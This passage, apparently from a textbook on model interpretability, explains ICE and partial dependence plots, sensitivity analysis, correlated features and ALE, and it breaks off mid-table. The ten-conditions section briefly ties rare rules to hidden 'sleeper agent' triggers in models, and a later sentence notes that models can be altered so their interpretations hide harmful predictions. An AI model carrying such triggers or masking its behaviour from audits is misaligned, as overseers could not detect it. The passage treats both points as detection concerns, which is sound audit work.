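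They then switched each patient's treatment in the model and recorded how the prediction changed. Most trials assign treatment at random, so the switch creates no unrealistic patients. The average line was flat, but the changes for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points, a spread of almost 20 per cent of the observed range of scores, which Goldstein and colleagues consider highly significant clinically. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted that married patients would do better with cognitive therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

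A clinic that saw only the PDP would conclude that the choice of treatment doesn't matter. The ICE plot suggests that it may matter a great deal, and for which patients. However, 156 patients is a small sample for a model with 38 inputs, and a flexible algorithm can find patterns in chance variation. The model accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in scores among the patients it was trained on, and would probably do worse on new ones. No one can check an individual patient's line, because each patient received only one of the two treatments.

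An average curve that slopes can also hide differences between people, as it did for the heart patients. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict diabetes in 332 people from seven measurements. The average predicted risk rose with the thickness of the skin over the triceps, a rough indicator of obesity. But the individual curves were flat for many people with thick skin and rose steeply for others with similar measurements, so the average had the right direction for some people but was accurate for hardly anyone.

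### Parallel curves and the line-up test

An additive model gives parallel ICE curves, as in the example of the flats. Conversely, if every possible row gives a parallel curve for a feature, the model is additive in that feature, because the curves all have the same shape and differ only by a constant for each row.

A partial dependence plot (PDP) can't show whether features act together, because parallel flat curves and crossing curves can have the same flat average. Goldstein and colleagues point out that nobody can recognise an additive model from its PDP alone.

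Parallel curves show that the swept feature doesn't interact with the others in the rows plotted, but the other features may still interact among themselves. In the formula *x*₁ + *x*₂ × *x*₃, all the curves for *x*₁ are parallel, although the effect of *x*₂ depends entirely on *x*₃.

The curves of a trained model are rarely exactly parallel. If we want to know only what the model does, this is no difficulty, since any difference between the curves is a real difference in its outputs. But the model may have picked up an interaction from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore devised a test of whether the process behind the data is additive too. They adapted it from earlier research on judging graphs, and it works like a police line-up:

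1. Fit an additive model to the data, with one part for the swept feature and one for all the others, and keep a list of its errors.
2. Make an artificial data set by shuffling the errors, or flipping their signs at random, and adding them to the additive model's predictions.
3. Train the original learning algorithm on the artificial data and draw its ICE plot. The swept feature has no interactions in these data, so if the curves aren't parallel, it is a false alarm.
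4. Repeat the last two steps until there are 19 artificial plots, hide the real plot among them, and ask someone to pick out the one that looks different.

If the real process is additive and the viewer hasn't seen the real plot before, they have a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct choice is therefore evidence of an interaction at the usual 5 per cent level.

For the depression trial, Goldstein and colleagues found that the real plot was clearly identifiable. This strengthens the case that the two treatments suit different patients, but it doesn't confirm that marital status is the relevant difference between those patients.

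The result was weaker for a small neural network trained to predict tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. On average, the predicted score rose with pH, which is higher in less acidic wines. The rise came mainly from high-alcohol wines, and for many low-alcohol wines the predicted score fell overall. Sweeping pH from its lowest to its highest value changed the predictions by roughly 40 per cent of the range of scores. Yet in the line-up, the real plot was easy to confuse with one of the artificial ones. The network certainly responds to pH differently in high- and low-alcohol wines, but a similar network could have produced much the same curves from data with no such difference.

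### Three bits

Colouring the curves by a second feature helps when two features interact, but it can fail completely when three do. Suppose a model takes three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This table gives the ICE curves for the first bit.

| Second and third bits | First bit set to 0 | First bit set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
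| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The partial dependence is flat at 0.5, and by symmetry it is the same for the other two bits. Fixing two bits at any values also gives an average of 0.5, because the third bit is 1 half the time and changing it always changes the output. Partial dependence on any one or two bits therefore shows no effect, although the three bits together determine the output.

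The ICE curves do better, because every one moves by the full amount. They show that the first bit matters in every row and that the direction of its effect depends on something else. But if the analyst colours the curves by the second bit alone or the third bit alone, half the curves of each colour rise and half fall. The pattern appears only when the analyst sorts the rows by both bits together. This is easy with three inputs, but with twenty, each feature has 171 possible pairs of partners.

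The curve is exactly flat only when the bits are fair. If each bit were 1 in 60 per cent of the rows, the partial dependence would rise from 0.48 to 0.52, which a careful analyst might notice. For an odd-or-even rule with ten such bits, the difference would shrink to about one in two million. This is an extreme case, since few quantities in medicine or housing follow such a rule, but it proves that no amount of data can recover what the averaging removes.

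### Ten conditions at once

ICE curves can miss an interaction too. Suppose a model has ten independent inputs, each of which is either on or off, and its output is 1 only if all ten are on. Sweeping the first input changes the output only in rows where the other nine are already on. If each input is on half the time, the share of such rows is

(1/2)⁹ = 1/512,

or about 2 in 1,000. In all the other rows, the ICE curve is flat at zero.

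A data set of 1,000 rows has about a 14 per cent chance of containing no row in which the first input makes a difference. All 1,000 curves would then be flat, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the input is irrelevant. Even if the input makes a difference in two rows, the PDP rises only from 0 to 0.002.

The analyst may not draw the curves that matter. As Britton notes, ICE plots of many rows become so crowded that the lines hide one another. The analyst can avoid this by drawing only some of the curves, as Goldstein and colleagues did for the wines. But if 2 of 1,000 curves move and the analyst draws 50 at random, the plot has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

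If each input is on only a tenth of the time, the share of rows with a moving curve falls to (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion. The curves are flat because varying one input changes the output in almost no row, not because effects cancel as they do in the example with three bits.

An analyst who knew of one case with all ten inputs on could easily discover the rule. Switching off each input in turn would lower the output from 1 to 0, so ten more queries would show that all ten inputs are necessary. One-feature changes can therefore detect this interaction, but only from the right starting point.

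How much the omission matters depends on the analyst's purpose. It matters very little to someone who only wants to know how the model treats typical cases. In the rarer version, a learning algorithm would almost never see all ten inputs on, so it could hardly learn the rule from ordinary data. But an analyst who suspects someone has hidden a trigger in the model, as researchers did with the "sleeper agents" described earlier, is looking for this kind of rule.

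### A cross inside a cube

Scientists and engineers face a similar problem in sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. Their models are often equations written by hand rather than learned from data. In one-at-a-time analysis, they set all the inputs to standard values, then change one input to its lowest and highest values and reset it before changing the next.

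Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, point out that even quantity times price contains an interaction that varying one input at a time misses. Suppose a firm expects to sell 100 units at €10 each, and either number could be up to 20 per cent higher or lower. Varying one at a time gives a revenue between €800 and €1,200. Varying both together gives anything from 80 × €8 = €640 to 120 × €12 = €1,440. Adding the separate changes of €200 gives €600 and €1,400, each €40 too low because of the interaction.

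Varying one input at a time leaves out a larger part of the feature space as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) introduced a geometric argument for this, and *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) repeated it. Three inputs can be represented as the three dimensions of a cube with sides of length 1. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time as far as it will go reaches the middle of a face but never a corner. All the points visited lie on a cross, which fits inside a sphere of radius ½ that just touches the faces.

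The sphere fills π/6 of the cube, or about half. In *k* dimensions, the share is

π^(*k*/2) / [2^*k* × Γ(*k*/2 + 1)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

| Number of inputs | Share of the space inside the sphere | Distance from centre to a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 52% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.58 |

With ten inputs, the sphere around the cross of tested points fills only about 0.25 per cent of the space. A corner, where every input has an extreme value, is over three times as far from the centre as any tested point. In *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a study of lithium-ion battery simulations, Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025) call 0.25 per cent a very generous upper bound on the share of the space tested, because the cross is only a tiny part of the sphere.

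Saltelli (2016) exaggerates in comparing this to "total blindness" about what a model does when all its inputs can vary. Any finite set of points has zero volume, even if the points are scattered at random, so zero volume alone isn't a reason to reject a method. A method should be judged by whether we can use the output at the tested points to work out the output elsewhere. For an additive model we can, as the flats example showed, however little of the space the cross fills.

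Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis only if the model is linear, meaning that each input has a constant slope that doesn't depend on the others. This is the right condition for an analyst who measures just one slope per input, or only the two ends of its range. The output *x*₁² + *x*₂, for example, is the same at *x*₁ = −1 as at *x*₁ = 1, so a test of those two ends would suggest that *x*₁ has no effect. Sweeping each input across its full range from a single starting point would be enough to describe this model, despite the curve, because the model is additive. If the inputs interacted, those two sweeps would not be enough.

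A single starting point can also make important inputs look unimportant. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024) consider two medical tests and a disease in a small Bayesian network, a model that links variables through tables of probabilities. When they raised the probability of a positive result on either test alone, the probability of disease barely changed. The slopes at the starting values were 0.015 and 0.060, so a rise of 10 percentage points would change the probability of disease by about 0.15 points for one test and 0.6 for the other. When they raised both together, the probability of disease rose steeply. They admit that the example is trivial, since anyone could have seen the joint effect in the model's tables, but a large network has too many tables to check this way.

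### How often researchers change one input at a time

To find out how common the practice is, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 fields and kept 280 that contained a sensitivity analysis or a related study of uncertainty. One-at-a-time methods appeared in 34 per cent of them, and global methods, which cover the input space more widely, in 41 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. The abstract gives 42 per cent as the share of papers that fail to explore the input space properly. A 2017 preprint of the review gives the same figure for one-at-a-time methods and 58 per cent for global ones, with no category for unclear cases.

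The share of flawed analyses depends on how we count the unclear ones. According to the preprint, 57 of the 280 papers definitely applied a one-at-a-time method to a nonlinear model, and another 125 were unclear about the method or the model. The flawed share is about 20 per cent if all the unclear papers are sound, 37 per cent if we leave them out, and 65 per cent if they are all flawed. Even the 20 per cent may be slightly too high, because some of the nonlinear models could have been additive.

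Kozlova and Yeomans more recently reviewed papers on real options models, which put a value on flexibility in investment, such as being able to delay building a power station until prices are clearer. Among the 131 papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis, 66 per cent changed one input at a time, 22 per cent changed two, and only four papers used global methods. The two reviews don't show a trend, since they cover different fields and only the first was limited to highly cited papers. In battery research, Zonta and colleagues describe one-at-a-time analysis as arguably the most common approach.

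### Starting from many rows

An ICE plot starts from many rows of data rather than one central point, so it isn't a one-at-a-time analysis in this sense. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) describes a closely related method called a radial design. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes each input once from there, and repeats the process from other random points. The paper describes this as one-at-a-time analysis repeated many times. It describes a single round as bad practice but recommends the repeated version as an improvement that takes little computation and still changes only one input per step. Saltelli and colleagues likewise classify methods as global if they repeat single changes at many points.

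This answers much of the geometric objection. If the input features are independent, the rows are spread over the space in the same proportions as real cases, and each sweep extends from its row in one direction. In Goldstein and colleagues' formula, a sweep of X₂ from one row has a slope of −5 or +5 and doesn't reveal that the other slope exists, but ten random rows have a 99.8 per cent chance of including both. The objection still applies to a single ICE curve, such as one drawn to explain a loan decision, if people treat it as a description of the whole model.

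A PDP uses the same queries as an ICE plot, so it covers the space just as well. It fails because positive and negative effects cancel in the average. Averaging the absolute changes would give 10 for X₂ instead of 0.

Even with many starting points, one-feature curves can miss a rule. In the example with ten conditions, an analyst would need about 1,530 rows for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one curve move when each input is on half the time, and about three billion when each is on a tenth of the time. Changing all the inputs together is no better at finding the rule. When inputs are on half the time, sweeping one on-off input from 1,000 rows takes 2,000 queries and should find about two rows where changing it affects the output. Of 2,000 random combinations, about two would have all ten inputs on. The rule is hard to find with either method because it applies so rarely.

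### The case for changing one thing

Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge why modellers like to change one input at a time. Any change in the output must then come from that input. They add that modellers often trust their standard values and don't want to move far from them, and that a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. But they see these crashes as a reason to change many inputs at once, because crashes expose mistakes in the program.

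The argument about causes is good, within limits. If the firm's sales and price both rise by 20 per cent, revenue goes up by €440, and there is no single correct way to divide this between them. Sales account for €200 if they change first and €240 if they change second. Kozlova and Yeomans similarly argue that when researchers change several inputs together in a scenario analysis, to represent a recession for example, the result doesn't show which input was responsible.

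A single change raises no such doubt, but the answer holds only for the current values of the other inputs. Selling 20 more units adds €200 at a price of €10 and €240 at a price of €12. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to quote either as *the* effect of sales. For a loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's score would change if only their income were higher, a sweep from their own row gives the right answer, even though the curve would look different for someone else.

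Researchers can change several inputs at once and still identify the cause. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1926) rejected the common advice to investigate only one question at a time. In the revenue example, testing the two increases separately takes three runs, which give €1,000, €1,200 and €1,200. A fourth run with both increases gives €1,440. The four runs show the effect of each input at both values of the other, and the extra €40 that neither increase produces alone. But testing every combination of two values for ten inputs takes 1,024 runs.

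*8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025) recommends one-at-a-time analysis for a few key inputs that researchers choose in advance, but warns that this method can't identify interactions. Global methods can, though the paper notes that a random combination of inputs may describe a biologically impossible system. Sweeping one input at a time can also create impossible cases when the input features aren't independent.

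## Feature combinations that cannot occur

A sweep changes one value in a row and keeps the others fixed, even if in reality they would have to change too. *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include both sex and pregnancy. To calculate partial dependence on pregnancy, an analyst sets every patient to "pregnant". If half the patients are men, half of these queries describe pregnant men.

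Any pair of dependent features can cause this problem. Sweeping the weight of someone over two metres tall can bring it below 50 kilos. Sweeping the number of rooms in the smallest flat of the earlier example produces a 30 m² flat with three rooms. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children and people who finished school before they were born in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The scikit-learn 1.0 manual included a warning that partial dependence and ICE plots of correlated features rely on "absurd data points".

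### Two models that agree on every patient

Suppose the risk of some complication is 30 per cent for pregnant women and 10 per cent for everyone else. A decision tree could reproduce these figures by separating men from women and then splitting the women by whether they are pregnant. An additive model could reproduce them by starting at 10 per cent and adding 20 points for pregnancy. The table compares the two models on data in which half the patients are men.

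| Predicted risk | Decision tree | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Women who are not pregnant | 10% | 10% |
| Pregnant women | 30% | 30% |
| Men | 10% | 10% |
| Pregnant men (none exist) | 10% | 30% |
| Partial dependence, "not pregnant" | 10% | 10% |
| Partial dependence, "pregnant" | 20% | 30% |

The two models make the same predictions for all real patients, so no test on them could show which model is better. Pregnancy raises the average prediction by 10 points in one model and 20 in the other, and the whole difference comes from the models' predictions for pregnant men.

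As Kronseder points out in *PDP and Correlated Features*, training reduces a model's errors on the training data but does not penalise strange outputs elsewhere. The model's output for an impossible combination of features therefore depends on how the learning method extrapolates, because the training data contain no such combinations.

The three flats are an extreme example. Each has exactly 30 m² per room, so for any number *a*, the formula

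price = *a* × area + (400 − 30*a*) × rooms

gives the right price for all of them. If *a* is 10, this is the original formula. If *a* is 0, the price is 400 × rooms, and a sweep of the area gives a flat line. If *a* is 20, the area curve is twice as steep as the original, and each extra room *lowers* the price by 200. The slope of the area curve could be any number at all without contradicting the data. Most dependent features are less tightly linked than this, so the data usually constrain the curve to some extent.

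Drawing the ICE curves separately doesn't remove the error when features are dependent, because the individual outputs may have no basis in the data. In the earlier case of cancelling slopes, those outputs were sound and only the average was misleading.

### Ten features, two of them correlated

Hooker and Mentch measured the damage on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They generated the data from the formula

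y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0 × x₆ + 0.5 × x₇ + 0.8 × x₈ + 1.2 × x₉ + 1.5 × x₁₀ + noise.

Each feature took values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version all ten features were independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9.

Their main measure was permutation importance. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each row gets some other row's value, and records how much the model's error grows. Shuffling creates the same kind of mismatched rows as a sweep. In the original correlated data, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.3 in only about 4 per cent of rows, compared with 49 per cent after shuffling.

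Hooker and Mentch ranked the features from 1 (least important) to 10. By the sizes of the coefficients, x₁ to x₅ should share an average rank of 6, with x₉ at 9 and x₁₀ at 10. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 observations, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations. (The caption of their graph gives the number as ten.)

When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in the correct order. At a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the correct order.

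More data reduced the error but didn't always remove it. In a second test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, and varied their correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even a weak correlation made the two features look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. Large samples corrected this when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the average rank of x₁ and x₂ fell as the sample grew without ever dropping below 5.

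The forests' partial dependence curve for x₁ was, if anything, closer to the true line when x₁ and x₂ were correlated. Forests tend to flatten a feature's effect near the ends of its range, and here they flattened x₁'s effect less. But analysts usually compare the curves of several features, and the other features' curves were still flattened, so x₁ looked too strong beside them. The networks' partial dependence curves for x₁ varied more from one simulation to the next, and their ICE curves deviated considerably from the true line.

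Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) report the same simulations in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the final version of the paper. They conclude that large errors require both a flexible learning method and correlated features and add that this combination is very common in practice.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test and confirmed only part of the result. At a correlation of 0.9, their forests exaggerated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but their networks gave almost the same values as with independent features. Flexible methods therefore don't always exaggerate importance when features are correlated. The networks' average squared error on new data was about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise and so the lowest any model could achieve. The forests' error was 0.12. Differences in software and training probably explain why the networks in the two studies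 behaved differently.

People also disagree about the correct importance of a correlated feature. Hooker and Mentch base it on the feature's coefficient, so correlation should not change the ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues count only what a feature contributes beyond the others. By their measure, the true importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when x₂ carries much the same information, which puts x₁ below x₇. The forests ranked x₁ too high by either standard.

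### Why forests drift and networks scatter

A smaller simulation by Hooker and Mentch shows where the errors come from. They generated 200 points from y = x₁ + noise and included a second feature, x₂, that had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect on y. On a square plot with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the points lie near the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right, and the other two corners are almost empty. A correct model's output would increase with x₁ and stay the same as x₂ changed.

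The forests were close to correct near the diagonal, but towards the empty corners their predictions also depended on x₂. Each tree divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. Every rectangle must contain some training points, so one that covers the empty bottom right corner can extend up the right-hand side, to points where both features are high, or along the bottom, to points where both are low. The first gives roughly the right prediction for the corner, and the second gives one that is far too low.

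Suppose that six trees in ten use points with an average outcome of 0.9 and the other four use points with an average of 0.1. For a case in the corner, whose true value is about 0.9, the forest predicts

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

As x₂ increases from this corner, the ICE curve rises from 0.58 to about 0.9, even though x₂ has no effect on the outcome. Trees use x₂ because, along the diagonal, it predicts the outcome nearly as well as x₁ does, and because each split in a forest is usually limited to a random subset of the features.

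This explains how an irrelevant feature can look important, but not why x₁ and x₂ both rose in the ten-feature ranking, where they had equal effects. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the two features account for more of the variation in the outcome when they rise and fall together. The variance of x₁ + x₂ nearly doubles, from 0.17 to about 0.32. Trees therefore split more often on x₁ or x₂ and follow their effects more closely than those of x₃, x₄ and x₅.

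Neural networks had a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same kind of data, and predictions varied from network to network much more away from the diagonal than near it. They suspect the cause is similar to what makes high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of their data.

An analyst can therefore test a network's curve by training the network again. If part of the curve changes, the data don't support that part. The same test can miss errors in a forest's curve, because the drift is systematic. Hooker and Mentch found it in the average of 100 forests, so a new forest would probably show the same drift.

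### Absurd outputs and plausible ones

A model that is accurate on real cases can still make large errors when it extrapolates, and some of these errors are easy to spot. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression on the Boston housing data, with an extra term for each pair of features. It was the most accurate of the three models they examined, explaining about 92 per cent of the variation in test prices. For one entry with a price of $8,800, it predicted $6,000. But when they calculated SHAP values, which also involves recombining features from different rows, one of the predictions for this entry was around minus a million dollars.

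A random forest cannot produce a price like that, because all its predictions are averages of observed prices. Recombining features had much less effect on the importance scores of a forest trained on the same data. But averaging also makes a forest's mistakes harder to notice, because a wrong prediction, such as the 0.58 in the empty corner, looks like any other.

The errors are sometimes small. Kronseder generated data in which three features had equal linear effects and two of them had a correlation of 0.9. For forests trained on this data, the partial dependence plots were not noticeably worse than with independent features. When one of the correlated features had a wavy effect instead, the plots distorted the effects of both correlated features.

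### Marking the observed points

Goldstein and colleagues suggest a way to see where a curve leaves the data, which is to put a dot on each ICE curve at the value that the row really has. They tested it on 1,000 observations from the formula

Y = 10 × X₁² + S + noise,

where S is 1 if X₂ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Both features range from −1 to 1, but no row has positive values of both. The rows are spread over the other three quadrants, with about a third in each.

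They trained a random forest, varied X₁, and coloured the curves by whether X₂ was positive. The curves for positive X₂ had dots only on the left, where X₁ is negative, but they still rose on the right, roughly in proportion to X₁². The forest had probably carried over the pattern from rows with negative X₂.

The forest's prediction matches the formula, but nothing in the data supports it. If the formula had made Y drop to zero whenever both features were positive, the training data would have been the same, and so would the curves. Goldstein and colleagues say that whether the extrapolation is desirable depends on its character and on the application, and that other algorithms will probably extrapolate differently.

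Goldstein and colleagues also use the dots to identify extrapolations in their results from real data. In the wine example, the predicted scores of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose as pH increased. No dots lay on the rising part, so they dismiss the rise as an extrapolation, probably driven by the high-alcohol wines. In the diabetes data, the highest curves belonged mainly to younger people, and the effect of thick skin on their predicted risk was also an extrapolation.

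Each curve has only one dot, and the dot doesn't show how far from it the curve can be trusted. The gap in the example was visible only because Goldstein and colleagues separated the curves by X₂. If they had plotted all the curves in one colour, the dots for negative X₂ would have filled the right-hand side and hidden the gap. With twenty features, an analyst may not know which one to separate the curves by.

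Checking for correlation first helps, but a correlation near zero doesn't show that two features are independent. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn that the usual measure detects only straight-line relationships, and they recommend adding at least one that can detect curved ones. For example, a building may use a lot of electricity on very cold and very hot days but little on mild ones. The correlation between temperature and electricity use could then be close to zero, although a sweep of temperature would still create freezing days with low electricity use.

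Molnar and colleagues also point out that a sweep can create unrealistic values even if the features are independent. If most incomes in the data are below €100,000 and one is €5 million, nearly all the points on an evenly spaced grid will be incomes that nobody in the data has. They recommend using values at fixed percentiles of the data, or values drawn from it at random.

### True of the model

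A curve that includes impossible combinations still describes the model's output accurately. The additive model does return 30 per cent for a pregnant man. Molnar and colleagues report that people call methods of this kind true to the model but not true to the data. One advantage of these methods is that a feature the model doesn't use always gets a flat curve, which some alternatives that respect the dependence between features don't guarantee.

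For some purposes, a true description of the model is enough. Molnar and colleagues say that extrapolation can be the right choice for someone who wants to know how a model responds outside its data, and models do receive inputs of this kind. If a clerk records a pregnant woman as male, the tree in the earlier example predicts a risk of 10 per cent and the additive model predicts 30 per cent. A hospital that worries about clerical errors should therefore check the predictions for pregnant men, which show that the tree would underestimate this patient's risk. An architect planning a 90 m² flat with one large room also has good reason to check what a price model predicts for it, but not to trust the result as a forecast.

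Partial dependence is an average, so its value depends on which cases are averaged. The scikit-learn manual describes a general method and a faster one for some tree-based models, and warns that they will probably disagree if the features are correlated. Suppose a tree predicts a price of 900 for large flats with at least three rooms and 700 for large flats with fewer. Half of all flats have at least three rooms, but 90 per cent of large flats do. Both methods describe this tree accurately, but they give different averages for large flats. The general method makes every flat large and averages the predictions, which gives 800. The faster method weights the tree's branches by the training data that reached them, which gives 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 700 = 880.

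People can also deliberately modify a model so that its partial dependence, which is an average, looks harmless while its predictions for real cases are harmful (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024, *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*).

A linear model's curves can also be right about the process behind the data, which is a stronger defence of them. Hooker and Mentch prove that each curve's slope equals its feature's coefficient, as it did for the flats, however strongly the features are correlated. If the real process has the same form as the model and the coefficients are estimated well, the curves are correct even for combinations that never occur.

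A linear model's one-feature curves can be wrong when two features are exact copies. Kronseder trained linear models on y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, with x₂ a duplicate of x₁. The curve for x₁ showed the combined effect of both, with a slope of 2 instead of 1, and the curve for x₂ failed. When the correlation was 0.9, the linear models' curves were still accurate.

The harder condition to meet is that the real process must keep the same form even where there are no data to check it. Kronseder imagines predicting the size of a potato from the amounts of soil and water, each as a share of some maximum. The size is the sum of the two shares, unless the plant has far too much of one for the other, in which case it dies and the size is zero. All the farmers in the data keep soil and water in proportion. A linear model could fit their harvests perfectly and still predict a good crop from plenty of water and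 almost no soil.

Even when a model correctly predicts which plants die, the average of its predictions can mislead. For example, three farms might each use equal amounts of soil and water, 0.2 of each on the first farm, 0.5 on the second and 0.8 on the third, with any mismatch between the two amounts killing the plant.

| | Soil set to 0.2 | Soil set to 0.5 | Soil set to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm with water at 0.2 | **0.4** | 0 | 0 |
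| Farm with water at 0.5 | 0 | **1.0** | 0 |
| Farm with water at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | **1.6** |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Bold type marks the real farms. Partial dependence rises by 0.4 as soil goes from 0.2 to 0.8, while the size on real farms rises by 1.2. The curve doesn't describe a change in soil alone either, because a farmer who starts at 0.2 and adds only soil loses the crop. Soil and water are dependent here, and they also interact. Every output in the table is correct, but the average is of little use to any of the farmers.

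### Reading curves as patterns among real cases

Hooker and colleagues distinguish auditing a model, or summarising how one fixed model behaves, from estimating the relationship that produced the data. Saying that an explanation is true of the model is a good defence in an audit, but it doesn't help when the model is a stand-in for the real relationship, which is often what analysts are interested in.

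Some analysts choose features by repeatedly training a model and dropping the least important feature. Hooker and colleagues warn that exaggerated importance scores could cause this procedure to keep x₁ and x₂, which carry nearly the same information, and discard features that predict the outcome better.

Kronseder shows a similar problem in data on daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The data include both the measured temperature and the "feels like" temperature, which are almost perfectly correlated. The partial dependence plot showed the full effect of either temperature on rentals when a model used only that one, but when a model used both, each curve was flatter and neither seemed to reflect the true effect of temperature. Both curves accurately showed how the model's prediction changes if one temperature changes and the other stays the same. But a rental company estimating how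 many bicycles it needs on a hot day has to consider both temperatures rising together.

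## Alternatives to one-feature curves and their own failures

To forecast rentals on hot days, the bicycle company can average the model's predictions for the hot days in its records. Both temperatures were high on those days, so the average includes only combinations that occurred. This is the simplest of several alternatives to partial dependence. Each removes a particular error, but most introduce another.

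Two small models illustrate the differences. Suppose the data have two input features, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in every row and have a mean of zero. One model returns x₂ without using x₁, and the other returns x₁ × x₂. An analyst wants a curve for x₁ for each model.

### Averaging over the cases that have the value

A conditional curve shows the average prediction for rows where the feature is at or near a given value. In *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, another chapter of his textbook, Molnar gives the example of a curve for living area, whose height at 30 m² could be the average prediction for all homes between 28 and 32 m². Some people call this kind of curve an M-plot, short for "marginal plot". Molnar finds the name confusing because the curve uses the conditional distribution.

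The conditional curve involves no extrapolation, but it mixes the effects of correlated features. In the model that returns x₂, the rows with x₁ = z also have x₂ = z, so the conditional curve rises with a slope of 1 even though changing x₁ never changes the model's output. The partial dependence curve is correctly flat.

The mixing can even reverse the direction of an effect. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, works through the formula

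200 + x₁ − 0.5 × x₂ + 0.1 × x₁ × x₂,

where x₁ averages 10, x₂ averages 50 and their correlation is −0.9. The partial dependence on x₂ rises by 0.5 per unit. But around x₂ = 50, the conditional curve *falls* by about 1.7 per unit, because rows with a higher x₂ tend to have a lower x₁, and x₁ has a much larger effect.

Grömping includes conditional plots only as an example of an unsuitable tool, which is fair if the aim is to learn what x₂ does in the model. But the bicycle company wants to know what the model predicts on days like the ones it expects, and the conditional curve is the right one for that.

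### Adding up small changes

Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu devised accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both extrapolation and this mixing of effects. The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of rows in each.
2. Run the model twice for each row, with the feature set first to the lower end and then to the upper end of the row's own interval. Keep the other features as they are, and subtract the first output from the second.
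3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Before the shift, the height of the curve at zₖ, the upper end of interval *k*, is

ALE(zₖ) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ,

where Dⱼ is the average of *f*(zⱼ, rᵢ) − *f*(zⱼ₋₁, rᵢ) over the rows in interval *j*, and rᵢ stands for row *i*'s other features.

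Each altered row stays close to a real one, because the feature's value moves only within that row's interval. The other features are the same in both runs, so subtracting the predictions removes any separate effect they have. For the model that returns x₂, every difference is zero and the ALE curve for x₁ is flat, as it should be. The method is also fast because it needs only two predictions per row, or 2,378 for the heart patients, compared with 59,450 for a partial dependence plot with 50 values.

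Molnar demonstrates the advantage of ALE plots with a model that returns x₁ + x₂, except when x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is below 0.3, where it returns 2. No data lie in that region. It causes steep jumps in the partial dependence plots, while the ALE plots are straight lines. Molnar adds that the region matters to someone who expects such cases in future, but that examining it should be a deliberate choice. In his own work, the two kinds of plot have mostly looked alike, even with correlated features. When they agree, he recommends partial dependence because it is easier to interpret.

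ALE can still extrapolate when its intervals are wide. In the earlier example of one €5 million income among much smaller ones, the last interval stretches to €5 million, so the calculation uses predictions for people who earn far less as if they earned €5 million. A yes-or-no feature has only one step, from no to yes, so an ALE calculation for pregnancy will include pregnant men unless the analyst leaves men out. Categories such as seasons or types of weather also need an order, and the result depends on the order chosen.

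### A product of two features

The model that returns x₁ × x₂ is a harder case. In an example with four rows, x₁ and x₂ are both −1.5 in the first row, −0.5 in the second, 0.5 in the third and 1.5 in the fourth. Each row's ICE curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope x₂. These slopes average zero, so the partial dependence curve is flat. The conditional curve at x₁ = z is z², because x₂ also equals z in the rows it uses. The table shows the ALE calculation.

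| Interval for x₁ | x₂ in the row | Output at lower end | Output at upper end | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
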